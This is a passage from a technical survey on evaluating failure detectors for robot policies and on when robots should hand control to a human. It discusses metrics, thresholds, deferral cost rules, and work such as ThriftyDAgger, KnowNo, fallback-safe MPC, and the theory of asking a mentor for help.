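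A metric that covers every threshold also can't show how a detector performs at the one threshold an operator has to choose. Seligmann and colleagues set thresholds from 20 successful rollouts, allowing at most 5% false alarms. With so few rollouts, the threshold is the highest score among them, so a single odd success can set it too high. On the block-handling task with the other policy, the half of VLA-FAIL that measures feature distance had a precision-recall area of 0.73 but caught only 3% of failures at its calibrated threshold. The timestep-wise accuracy in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* combines accuracy with earliness at a single threshold, so it would reflect such a low detection rate.

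### Whether an early alarm is a good alarm

AUCPDT gives the best score to an alarm at the start of a failed rollout, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Some researchers instead mark when the failure begins and compare the alarm with that moment, but they disagree about which alarms should count. Podolinsky and colleagues count a failure as caught in time only if the alarm comes at or before that moment. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) credits its detector only for alarms at or after it, and reports earlier alarms separately.

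Each rule suits a different purpose. The surgical rule tests whether the detector recognises a failure, and an alarm before anything has gone wrong may be a false alarm in a rollout that later happened to fail. Podolinsky and colleagues' rule tests whether the robot could still have avoided the failure. The choice can matter a lot. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), between 29% and 38% of one monitor's alarms came before the simulator's failure onset on two groups of tasks. These could be good predictions or random alarms in rollouts that happened to fail. The share of successful rollouts with an alarm at the same threshold helps to tell which, since a monitor that sounds at random would also sound on successes.

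Seligmann and colleagues don't mark the moment of failure because marking it takes a lot of work and because the choice is arbitrary when a policy can retry. If a gripper misses a mushroom three times and then runs out of time, any of the three misses could be the failure. Podolinsky and colleagues' video model makes the annotation easy, but the choice of miss is still arbitrary.

Zhu and colleagues describe a rollout in which the timing of the test matters. After 60 actions, the arm was moving normally and its risk score was 42%. It then barely moved from about the 68th action to the 180th and ran out of time, so the test counts the rollout as a missed failure, although there may have been nothing to detect at the 60th action. In another rollout, the arm paused briefly while grasping and the risk score rose to 52%. The robot finished the task 43 actions later, so judged by the outcome, this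 was a false alarm.

An alarm at the moment of failure can be too late. A useful test would therefore count an alarm as timely only if it leaves enough time for the robot's fallback, so researchers would have to say what the fallback is.

### Labels that depend on the policy and the operator

The label "failed" applies only to one rollout of one version of a policy, while a label like "camera moved" stays correct after the policy is retrained. As with model scope, retraining can turn correct alarms into false ones, but here researchers would have to run the robot again to find out which. Podolinsky and colleagues point out that their predictor takes under seven seconds to retrain after a policy changes, but it also needs new rollouts with new labels, which take much longer to collect on a real robot.

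Detectors can also behave differently with different policies. STAC had a near-perfect precision-recall area with X-VLA but 0.45 with the other policy that Seligmann and colleagues tested on the same benchmark. Part of this gap may come from different failure rates, because random guessing gives a precision-recall area equal to the failure rate. On the LIBERO-PRO suites above, that would be about 0.02 for the easiest suite and 0.79 for the one with moved objects. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on both.

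The label also depends on the definition of failure. VLA-Scope counts a rollout as a failure if the arm hasn't finished after 220 actions, so an attempt that only needed more time gets the same label as one that dropped the bowl. *FailBench* (2026) criticises existing failure benchmarks because each one typically covers one robot, one family of tasks and one definition of failure. It combines 2,197 attempts from fourteen public sources to test detectors across different robots, tasks and definitions of failure.

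Human operators complicate the labels further. Lee and Har count a real rollout as a failure if someone stopped it early for safety, which is reasonable, but the label then records the operator's judgement of what was about to happen. Labelling is also difficult when an alarm triggers a correction and the robot succeeds. If researchers label that rollout a success, a correct alarm looks false, but labelling it a failure assumes that the robot would have failed without help, which the test was supposed to establish.

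Agia avoids this by recording rollouts without intervention and running the detectors on the recordings afterwards, so the outcome is known and every detector gets the same data. This method can't show whether a correction would have worked, and it leaves out the detector's effect on the robot. Seligmann and colleagues tested STAC and two other baselines on recordings because all three were too slow to run on their robot in real time. They also warn that extra delay can disturb the closed loop and push the robot into unfamiliar states.

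If failures do little harm, an operator can also test the detector during use by ignoring a random share of its alarms. If the detector raises 100 alarms and the operator ignores 30 of them at random, 21 failures among those 30 rollouts would suggest that about 70% of all the alarms were correct. Comparing that failure rate with the rate in the other 70 rollouts, where the operator intervened, shows how much the corrections helped.

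### The case for keeping the old test

Testing a detector against dataset labels is much cheaper than testing it against task outcomes. An engineer can collect a thousand images of snow without crashing a drone, and can test a novelty detector on them before the policy exists. The labels also remain valid when the policy changes. Lee and Har add that recorded failures may not cover the failures that occur in new conditions, so an expensive outcome test can still miss them.

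Detectors are harder to test on good robots because good robots rarely fail. In the LIBERO-PRO suite with a success rate of 97.8%, 500 rollouts produced only 11 failures. Each failure accounts for one eleventh of the AUROC, or 0.09, so random network distillation's lead of 0.02 over PFD in that suite means almost nothing. The real-robot test in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* also had a small sample, so its best monitor's AUROC of 0.84 had a 95% interval from 0.64 to 1.00.

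Researchers often make the task harder so that the robot fails often enough to test a detector. Podolinsky and colleagues blocked the camera's view in half the rollouts of one benchmark because the policies seldom failed otherwise. This is a sensible way to get data, but these failures may differ from those in ordinary use, so the outcome test also depends on an artificial choice of conditions.

These are good reasons to keep the old test for a detector whose job is to notice change. A novelty detector that checks whether a failure predictor is still in familiar conditions should be able to recognise unfamiliar ones, and testing it against dataset labels measures that directly. The labels are also useful for a quick first screening, since a camera monitor that can't detect heavy smoke probably shouldn't go on to a flight test.

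Testing whether a detector recognizes novel inputs can't support a claim that it predicts failure. Guérin and colleagues found that image monitors ranked differently when scored on detecting the model's errors, and the LIBERO-PRO results show that novelty can be a very poor guide to which robot rollouts fail. If researchers can't collect enough failures to measure how many a detector catches, they can still report its false alarms on successful rollouts and say that its ability to catch failures is unknown.

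### What a sound evaluation reports

- The version of the policy, the definition of failure (including any time limit), and who or what assigned the labels.
- Which cases count as positive. If the paper gives an AUROC for detecting shifts, it should give a separate one for predicting failures.
- The number of successes and failures for each kind of change and for ordinary conditions.
- The share of failures caught and the share of successes with a false alarm over the whole rollout, using the rule and threshold that the robot would use in practice.
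- The number of rollouts still running at each time for which the paper gives a score.
- How long before the failure the alarm came, how long the fallback needs, and how the average treats missed failures.
- Results for simple baselines, such as a random score, a monitor that always sounds, and a rule based only on the kind of change.
- The performance of the whole system, including failures that an earlier filter removed.
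- The data used to choose thresholds and settings, especially any recorded failures.
- Intervals that allow for rollouts of the same task being alike, and separate results for tasks and kinds of change that the detector did not train on.
- What happened after each alarm, and how the researchers established what the robot would have done without an intervention.

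## When the robot should hand over to a human

An alarm helps only if the robot can then do something better than carry on with its policy. Often the best alternative is deferral, which means handing a decision or the controls to a human. But deferral takes up the human's time, and a drone that calls its operator over every unfamiliar lawn may not be worth using.

### Weighing a call against a failure

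Suppose that a robot fails with probability p if it carries on alone and with probability q if a human helps. A failure does harm H, and a call for help costs c in the same units. Asking is worthwhile when the fall in the failure probability, multiplied by the harm, exceeds the cost of the call:

(p − q)H > c

The robot should therefore ask for help when p is above q + c/H. Suppose a call costs 1 and the robot fails 2% of the time even with help. It should then ask when its risk of failing without help is above 7% if a failure costs 20, or above 52% if a failure costs 2.

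Zhu and colleagues' simulated arm failed on 27.5% of rollouts when the object layout changed and on 77.5% when the camera moved. The table gives the expected loss for each choice under these assumptions.

| Change | Carry on, if failure costs 20 | Ask, if failure costs 20 | Carry on, if failure costs 2 | Ask, if failure costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 5.5 | 1.4 | 0.55 | 1.04 |
| Camera | 15.5 | 1.4 | 1.55 | 1.04 |

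The camera change justifies calling a human in both cases, but the layout change does so only if a failure costs 20. The arm, the policy and the scene are the same whatever a failure costs, so an engineer can't use the robot's inputs or failure rate alone to decide when it should call a human.

The human's failure rate matters as much as the robot's. If the human has to steer the arm using the moved camera, handing over might cut the failure rate only from 77.5% to 50%. If a failure costs 2 and a call costs 1, the call reduces the expected cost of failure by only 0.55, so the arm should carry on despite its high risk of failure.

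### What each definition supplies

A novelty detector gives a warning, before the robot acts, that earlier estimates of p may no longer apply. It does not estimate p itself, and a perfect one flags the layout change and the camera change alike.

Model scope is about the chance that a model's output is wrong. An engineer still has to convert that into a chance of failing the task. Suppose a monitor estimates a 30% chance that a drone has misread a landing site, and one misreading in ten leads to damage. Then p is about 3%, and the drone should land without asking a human under either threshold.

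The performance-based definition is based directly on failures, but it compares the robot's performance at a new site with its performance in training, whereas the deferral rule compares the robot's performance with a human's. A site can therefore be OOD even if the robot needs no help there, and the robot may need to ask for help at a site that is within distribution.

A rule based on a site's average failure rate can also miss the flights that need help. In the foggy coastal town, 60% of flights are foggy, and the drone fails on 10% of those and 1% of the rest. The average is 6.4%, just below the 7% threshold, so the rule would never call for help. Its expected cost would be 1.28 per flight, compared with 1.4 for asking on every flight and 0.92 for asking only in fog.

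A failure predictor comes closest to estimating each rollout's probability of failure, p, if its scores are accurate probabilities. Even then, the threshold for handing over has to depend on how bad a failure would be. VLA-Scope's threshold of 0.5 is about right if a failure is twice as bad as a handover, but far too high if it is 20 times as bad.

### Stop, act or ask

Farid and colleagues' site detector outputs OOD, within distribution or unknown, and an operator might match these outputs to stopping, acting and asking.

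| Output | Response | Where the response can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OOD | Stop using the robot there until engineers have retrained it | The failure rate may have risen only from 1% to 3% |
| Within distribution | Let the robot act alone | The robot may fail just as often as it did in training, which may be too often |
| Unknown | Have a human supervise | A reliable robot may stay in this category for hundreds of flights |

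This mapping suits decisions about how to run a site, because the detector needs several finished rollouts and can't classify a single moment. Supervising the robot when the result is "unknown" also complicates the test, because a takeover hides how the rollout would have ended. The operator could count every takeover as a failure, which is cautious, but a nervous supervisor's unnecessary takeovers would then make the site look worse than it is.

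The cost calculation should also include stopping. Suppose abandoning a delivery costs 3, a crash costs 20, and asking a human costs 1. If the human then fails 2% of the time, asking has an expected cost of 1.4, which is less than the cost of stopping. If the human would fail 15% of the time, asking has an expected cost of 4, and the drone should stop whenever its own risk of crashing is above 15%. Stopping is therefore the better response to high risk when the human can't help much or can't respond in time.

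### Novelty or risk

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses both novelty and predicted failure as reasons to call a human. The robot learns from demonstrations and then from a human supervisor's corrections during practice. To measure novelty, the researchers train several copies of the policy on different samples of the demonstrations and compute how much the copies' actions vary. To measure the risk of failure, they train a network to estimate the chance that the robot will reach its goal, with later successes counting for less, and subtract this estimate from 1.

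The robot hands over if either score is above its threshold. A high novelty score is enough on its own because the risk network has learned only from familiar states and may be wrong elsewhere. A high risk score is enough on its own because some familiar steps leave little room for error, such as bringing a fork close to a person's mouth. FIPER raises an alarm only if both of its scores are high. Handing over when either score is high leads to more calls to a human but fewer missed failures, so it suits tasks where a failure is much worse than an extra call.

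The human supervisor keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to the supervisor's and the estimated risk is below the median for past states. This test is stricter than the one for handing over to the supervisor, so control doesn't keep switching back and forth.

In Hoque and colleagues' method, the user sets a budget for how often the robot calls a human, such as on 1% of time steps. Each threshold is then the score that only 1% of the robot's past states exceeded, so it doesn't depend on how much harm a failure would do. In simulation, novelty triggered calls on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%. The call rate should stay near the budget only while new states resemble past ones, so the robot could call far more often in an unfamiliar building.

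In the main test, a simulated arm had to thread a ring over a cylinder. Hoque and colleagues trained a separate policy with each trigger, then ran each policy alone and with a human on call.

| Trigger | Successes alone | Successes with a human on call |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty or risk | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| Novelty only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |

With a human on call, the difference between 20 and 18 successes could easily be chance, but the difference between 20 and 12 probably isn't. Novelty was therefore the more useful trigger on this task, though the policies also differed, so the comparison isn't clean. In successful runs with the combined trigger, the human took about 20% of the actions, so the robot was still far from independent.

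Hoque and colleagues also tested the method on a surgical robot that routes a cable around four pegs. The robot succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts on its own and in all 15 with a human on call. A policy trained only on the original demonstrations never succeeded.

### Asking when the instruction is ambiguous

A robot sometimes needs information that only the person has. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two on the counter, one plastic and one metal. Everything in the scene may be familiar, and the robot as competent as it was in training, so none of the definitions of OOD would necessarily give it a reason to ask.

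KnowNo uses a large language model (LLM) as the robot's planner. The LLM proposes four next steps, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The LLM then gives each option a confidence, and the system keeps every option above a threshold. The robot acts if one option remains and asks the person to choose if several do. If the confidences are 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, the robot asks at a threshold of 0.3 but chooses the plastic bowl at 0.4.

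Ren and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration on 400 scenarios with known correct answers. If the user asks for 85% success, the threshold is low enough that the correct option scores above it in at least 85% of new scenarios, with 99% confidence over the random draw of the calibration set. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate on the lowest confidence the LLM gave to any correct step in the sequence. The guarantee then covers the whole task even though the steps depend on each other.

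The guarantee holds only if new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios, the text given to the LLM describes the scene correctly, the arm carries out the chosen step, and the person answers correctly. In a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, the plan was right in 87% of trials, above the target of 85%, but the robot completed the task in only 76%, so it sometimes failed even with the right plan.

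The success target also counts all mistakes equally, whether the robot heats the wrong plastic bowl or starts a fire by heating the metal one. A user who cares about the difference would need a stricter target for dangerous instructions. *LBAP* (2024) changes the trigger by combining the LLM's confidence with an estimate of whether the robot can carry out each step.

### A fallback for when nobody answers

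A flying drone can't wait indefinitely for a human to answer. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, criticise earlier systems for assuming that a fallback, such as handing over to a human, is always safe. Their controller makes sure a safe fallback exists before the drone needs one.

A model predictive control (MPC) controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. This controller makes two plans each time. One uses the camera to pursue the task. The other, the fallback, uses only sensors that keep working when the vision system fails, and it must end in a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot can stay safe without vision. For a delivery drone, the recovery set might be "landed, and not on a road". Both plans begin with the same action, so if vision fails after that action, the drone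 can still follow the rest of the fallback.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road. It slowed as it approached and crossed only when it had found a plan that would let it land on the far side. A rival controller looked for a fallback only after its vision had failed, and its drone landed on the road. The researchers gave the drone a perfect monitor, so the simulation tested planning but not detection.

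Researchers tested a monitor on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position, and rain, snow or darkness could degrade the images. The monitor used an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which is a novelty score, but the researchers set the threshold on that score to catch large errors in the position estimate. An estimate counted as wrong if its heading was off by more than 7 degrees or its distance from the centre line was off by more than 1.3 metres. The fallback was to brake to a stop.

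The probability of missing such a fault is at most

δ + 1/(N + 1)

where N is the number of calibration runs that contained a fault and δ is a tolerance the engineer chooses. With 49 such runs and δ at 3%, the limit is 5%. Unlike FAIL-Detect's calibration, this one limits missed faults, so it needs examples of them. The limit also weakens if the weather in use differs from the weather in calibration.

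After 100 calibration runs, Sinha and colleagues tested the system on 900 new runs. With the limit at 5%, there were almost no false alarms. With the limit at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, though without the monitor it would have in over 80% of the runs that were stopped. The other stops were unnecessary, because a wrong position estimate doesn't always lead to failure. The controller can't return to normal operation after a stop, so a human would still have to step in.

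### Whether an alarm is worth a call

FIPER, SAFE and VLA-TuG, the failure detectors that followed in 2025 and 2026, set their thresholds from error rates. The deferral rule can still be applied to their alarms, because p after an alarm is the chance that the alarm is correct. On LIBERO-X, VLA-TuG guarantees that this chance is at least about 71%, which justifies a call whether the loss from a failure is 2 or 20. For a robot that rarely fails, the minimum is about 8%, which barely justifies a call if the loss is 20.

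Agia's 2026 dissertation also covers planning, where the aim is to estimate and maximise the chance that a whole sequence of behaviours will succeed. With an accurate estimate, a robot could ask a human for help before it starts moving, when asking probably disrupts the task least.

### When a mistake can't be undone

As H grows, the threshold falls towards the human's own failure rate. Suppose a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a call, and the drone crashes on 0.01% of flights with a human's help. The drone should then ask whenever its risk is above 0.02%. Engineers would need about 15,000 flights without a crash to show from outcomes alone, at 95% confidence, that the risk is below this level. They might collect that many in familiar conditions, but not in conditions the drone has just encountered. If harm is irreversible, unfamiliarity is therefore a good reason to ask even when nothing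 suggests that the robot will fail.

Two groups of researchers have given this argument a mathematical form, in which a learning agent can ask a mentor to choose an action.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that assigns a probability to each of many models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a fixed threshold β, then picks the policy whose worst result across those models is best.

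Suppose four models have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. A bold plan would score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in the first three, and a cautious plan would score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. If β is 0.85, the agent considers only the first two models and chooses the bold plan, whose worst score is 0.8. If β is 0.95, it must also consider the third model, where the bold plan scores 0.1, so it chooses the cautious plan.

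To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor, according to their probabilities. It calculates how well that mentor would do in that world and defers if the result exceeds the worst-case value of its own cautious plan by more than a random margin. For example, if the plan's worst-case value is 0.4, the mentor would earn 0.8, and the margin is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, the agent defers 20% of the time.

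Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove that for any event in a broad class, such as a kind of accident that nobody has thought to describe, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause the event before the mentor does. The proofs assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the models the agent considers. The agent is impractical to build because the calculations are intractable in general.

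**Asking when an input is far from earlier ones.** *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) avoids Bayesian calculations. At each step, the agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these chances. It never observes them, just as a real robot can see whether it has crashed but not how likely a crash was. A test based on lost performance therefore has no data here until the catastrophe has happened.

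They prove that an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps will, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and learning which is safe in one section gives no information about the others. The agent can ask about only a few sections and has to guess in the rest, so small risks accumulate. After 1,000 wrong guesses with a 0.5% risk each, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than 1%.

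The positive result needs two further assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting where mistakes are recoverable. The other is local generalization, which limits the extra risk of using the mentor's answer for one input on another input:

extra risk ≤ L × distance between the two inputs

where L is a constant. The agent learns which policies agree with the mentor and asks at random now and then to keep learning. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every input on which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. With these rules, both the share of steps on which it asks and the total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor go to zero as the number of steps grows.

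Plaut and colleagues note that an OOD detector's score could replace the distance in this rule. Their theorem is therefore a strong argument for the input-based definition. The mentor's earlier answers may not apply to an unfamiliar input, and the agent asks for help without needing to know what could go wrong.

The guarantee is much weaker for inputs with many dimensions. If n is the number of dimensions and T the number of steps, the extra risk shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million steps give these values:

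| Dimensions | Limit on extra risk | Steps on which the agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | about 720,000 |

These figures only show how the limits scale, and a real agent might do much better. But robot policies often use features with hundreds of dimensions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a robot will be both safe and mostly independent within a realistic number of steps.

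Both theories compare the agent with its mentor, so they offer little reassurance if the mentor performs badly. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if there is no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the system at all. Local generalization can also fail if the features leave out something that matters. For example, a mentor who can feel the wind may choose different actions for two identical depth images, even though the distance between the images is zero.

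The 2024 paper ended with an open question about environments where actions have lasting consequences and the agent gets only one attempt. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) presents an algorithm for such environments that keeps both its lost reward and its number of questions small relative to the number of steps. Its average loss per step goes to zero, whereas in the earlier result the total loss went to zero.

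### Late handovers and divided attention

These theories assume that mentors answer at once and don't get tired, but a real operator needs time to notice the call, understand the situation and take control. Suppose a late handover raises the failure rate with help from 2% to 20%. If a failure is 20 times as bad as a call for help, the robot should then ask only when its own risk of failure exceeds 25%, rather than 7%. Asking earlier is usually better than asking less often, even though earlier predictions of failure tend to be less accurate.

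The robot also needs somewhere safe to wait. In Sinha and colleagues' simulations, wind could push an uncorrected drone sideways at about a third of a metre per second. At that rate, if a drone can't determine its position and hovers for 30 seconds until an operator responds, it could drift 10 metres. A fallback plan that first takes the drone to a landing site would give the operator as much time as necessary.

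Hoque and colleagues measured how calls affect the people who receive them. Ten participants each supervised three simulated robots on the ring task while playing a card-matching game that needs concentration. They stopped playing whenever a robot called. With one method, HG-DAgger, they watched the robots constantly instead of playing and decided when to take over. The table gives averages for each session.

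| Method | Interventions | Tasks the robots completed | Pairs of cards found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (the human decides) | 10.6 | 5.1 | did not play |
| SafeDAgger (calls when the robot's action would probably differ from the human's) | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger (the same, with longer interventions) | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger (calls for novelty or risk) | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

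The robots got less done when participants watched them constantly than when participants answered ThriftyDAgger's calls for help and played a game in between. Participants who watched constantly also reported more frustration and mental load. The study was small, and the simulated robots could wait safely for help, so the results don't show how people would cope with three drones in the air.

Hoque and colleagues model a supervisor's burden as the number of switches multiplied by the sum of the switching delay and the length of an intervention. In their tests with a human on call, SafeDAgger needed about 4 interventions and 19.5 human actions per successful run, and ThriftyDAgger needed 1.35 interventions and 21.3 actions. If switching took no time, the burdens would be about equal. If each switch took 10 steps, the burden would be about 60 for SafeDAgger and 35 for ThriftyDAgger. A few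 long interventions are therefore less of a burden than many short ones when the operator needs time to get oriented.

A single penalty per call also doesn't account for the fact that robots often need help at the same time. If fog makes ten drones call one operator at once and each call takes two minutes, the last drone waits 18 minutes. The penalty for a call should then be much higher than on a clear day, and some of the drones should land instead of calling.

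False alarms could also make the operator's help worse. If only 8% of calls are necessary, an operator may check each one less carefully. Cohen and Hutter raise a related problem for systems in which a human watches and intervenes. A person who would never take a dangerous series of actions may not recognise one when an agent begins it.

### Whether the human is part of the system

Ren and colleagues also tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences. With a target success rate of 75%, the arm completed 74% of the tasks and asked for help in 92% of the trials. An arm that never asked completed 38%. The arm's success rate is therefore 74% if the person who answers counts as part of the system, and 38% if not.

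Under the performance-based definition, whether a new site is out of distribution can depend on whether the human operator counts as part of the system. Suppose a drone calls its operator on 5% of flights in training and on 95% at a new site, and the operator's help keeps the failure rate at 2% in both places. If the operator counts as part of the system, the site is within distribution because the failure rate is the same, although the drone can hardly complete a flight alone.

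The same thing can happen when engineers change the robot. Ren and colleagues replaced KnowNo's LLM with one that gave less useful confidences. The share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the robot needed help in 86% of trials, up from 67%. Because the robot asked more questions, the success rate alone didn't show that the new model was weaker.

One solution is to include the calls in the cost. If a call counts as 1 and a failure as 20, the average cost per flight is 0.45 in training and 1.35 at the new site, so the new site is OOD. But Farid and colleagues' test requires costs between 0 and 1, and dividing by the maximum of 21 leaves a difference of only about 0.04. Detecting that difference would take about 800 flights, even if the engineers knew the training cost exactly.

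The operator would do much better by testing the calls separately, with a cost of 1 for a flight with a call and 0 for one without. If the call rate in training is at most 5%, two flights that both have calls are enough for the p-value test to output OOD. The operator should still track failures, since a robot can also get worse without calling more often.

Evaluating the system without the human measures how well the robot would do alone. A company that wants to remove its operators needs to know this, but the test requires letting the robot continue when it would have asked for help.
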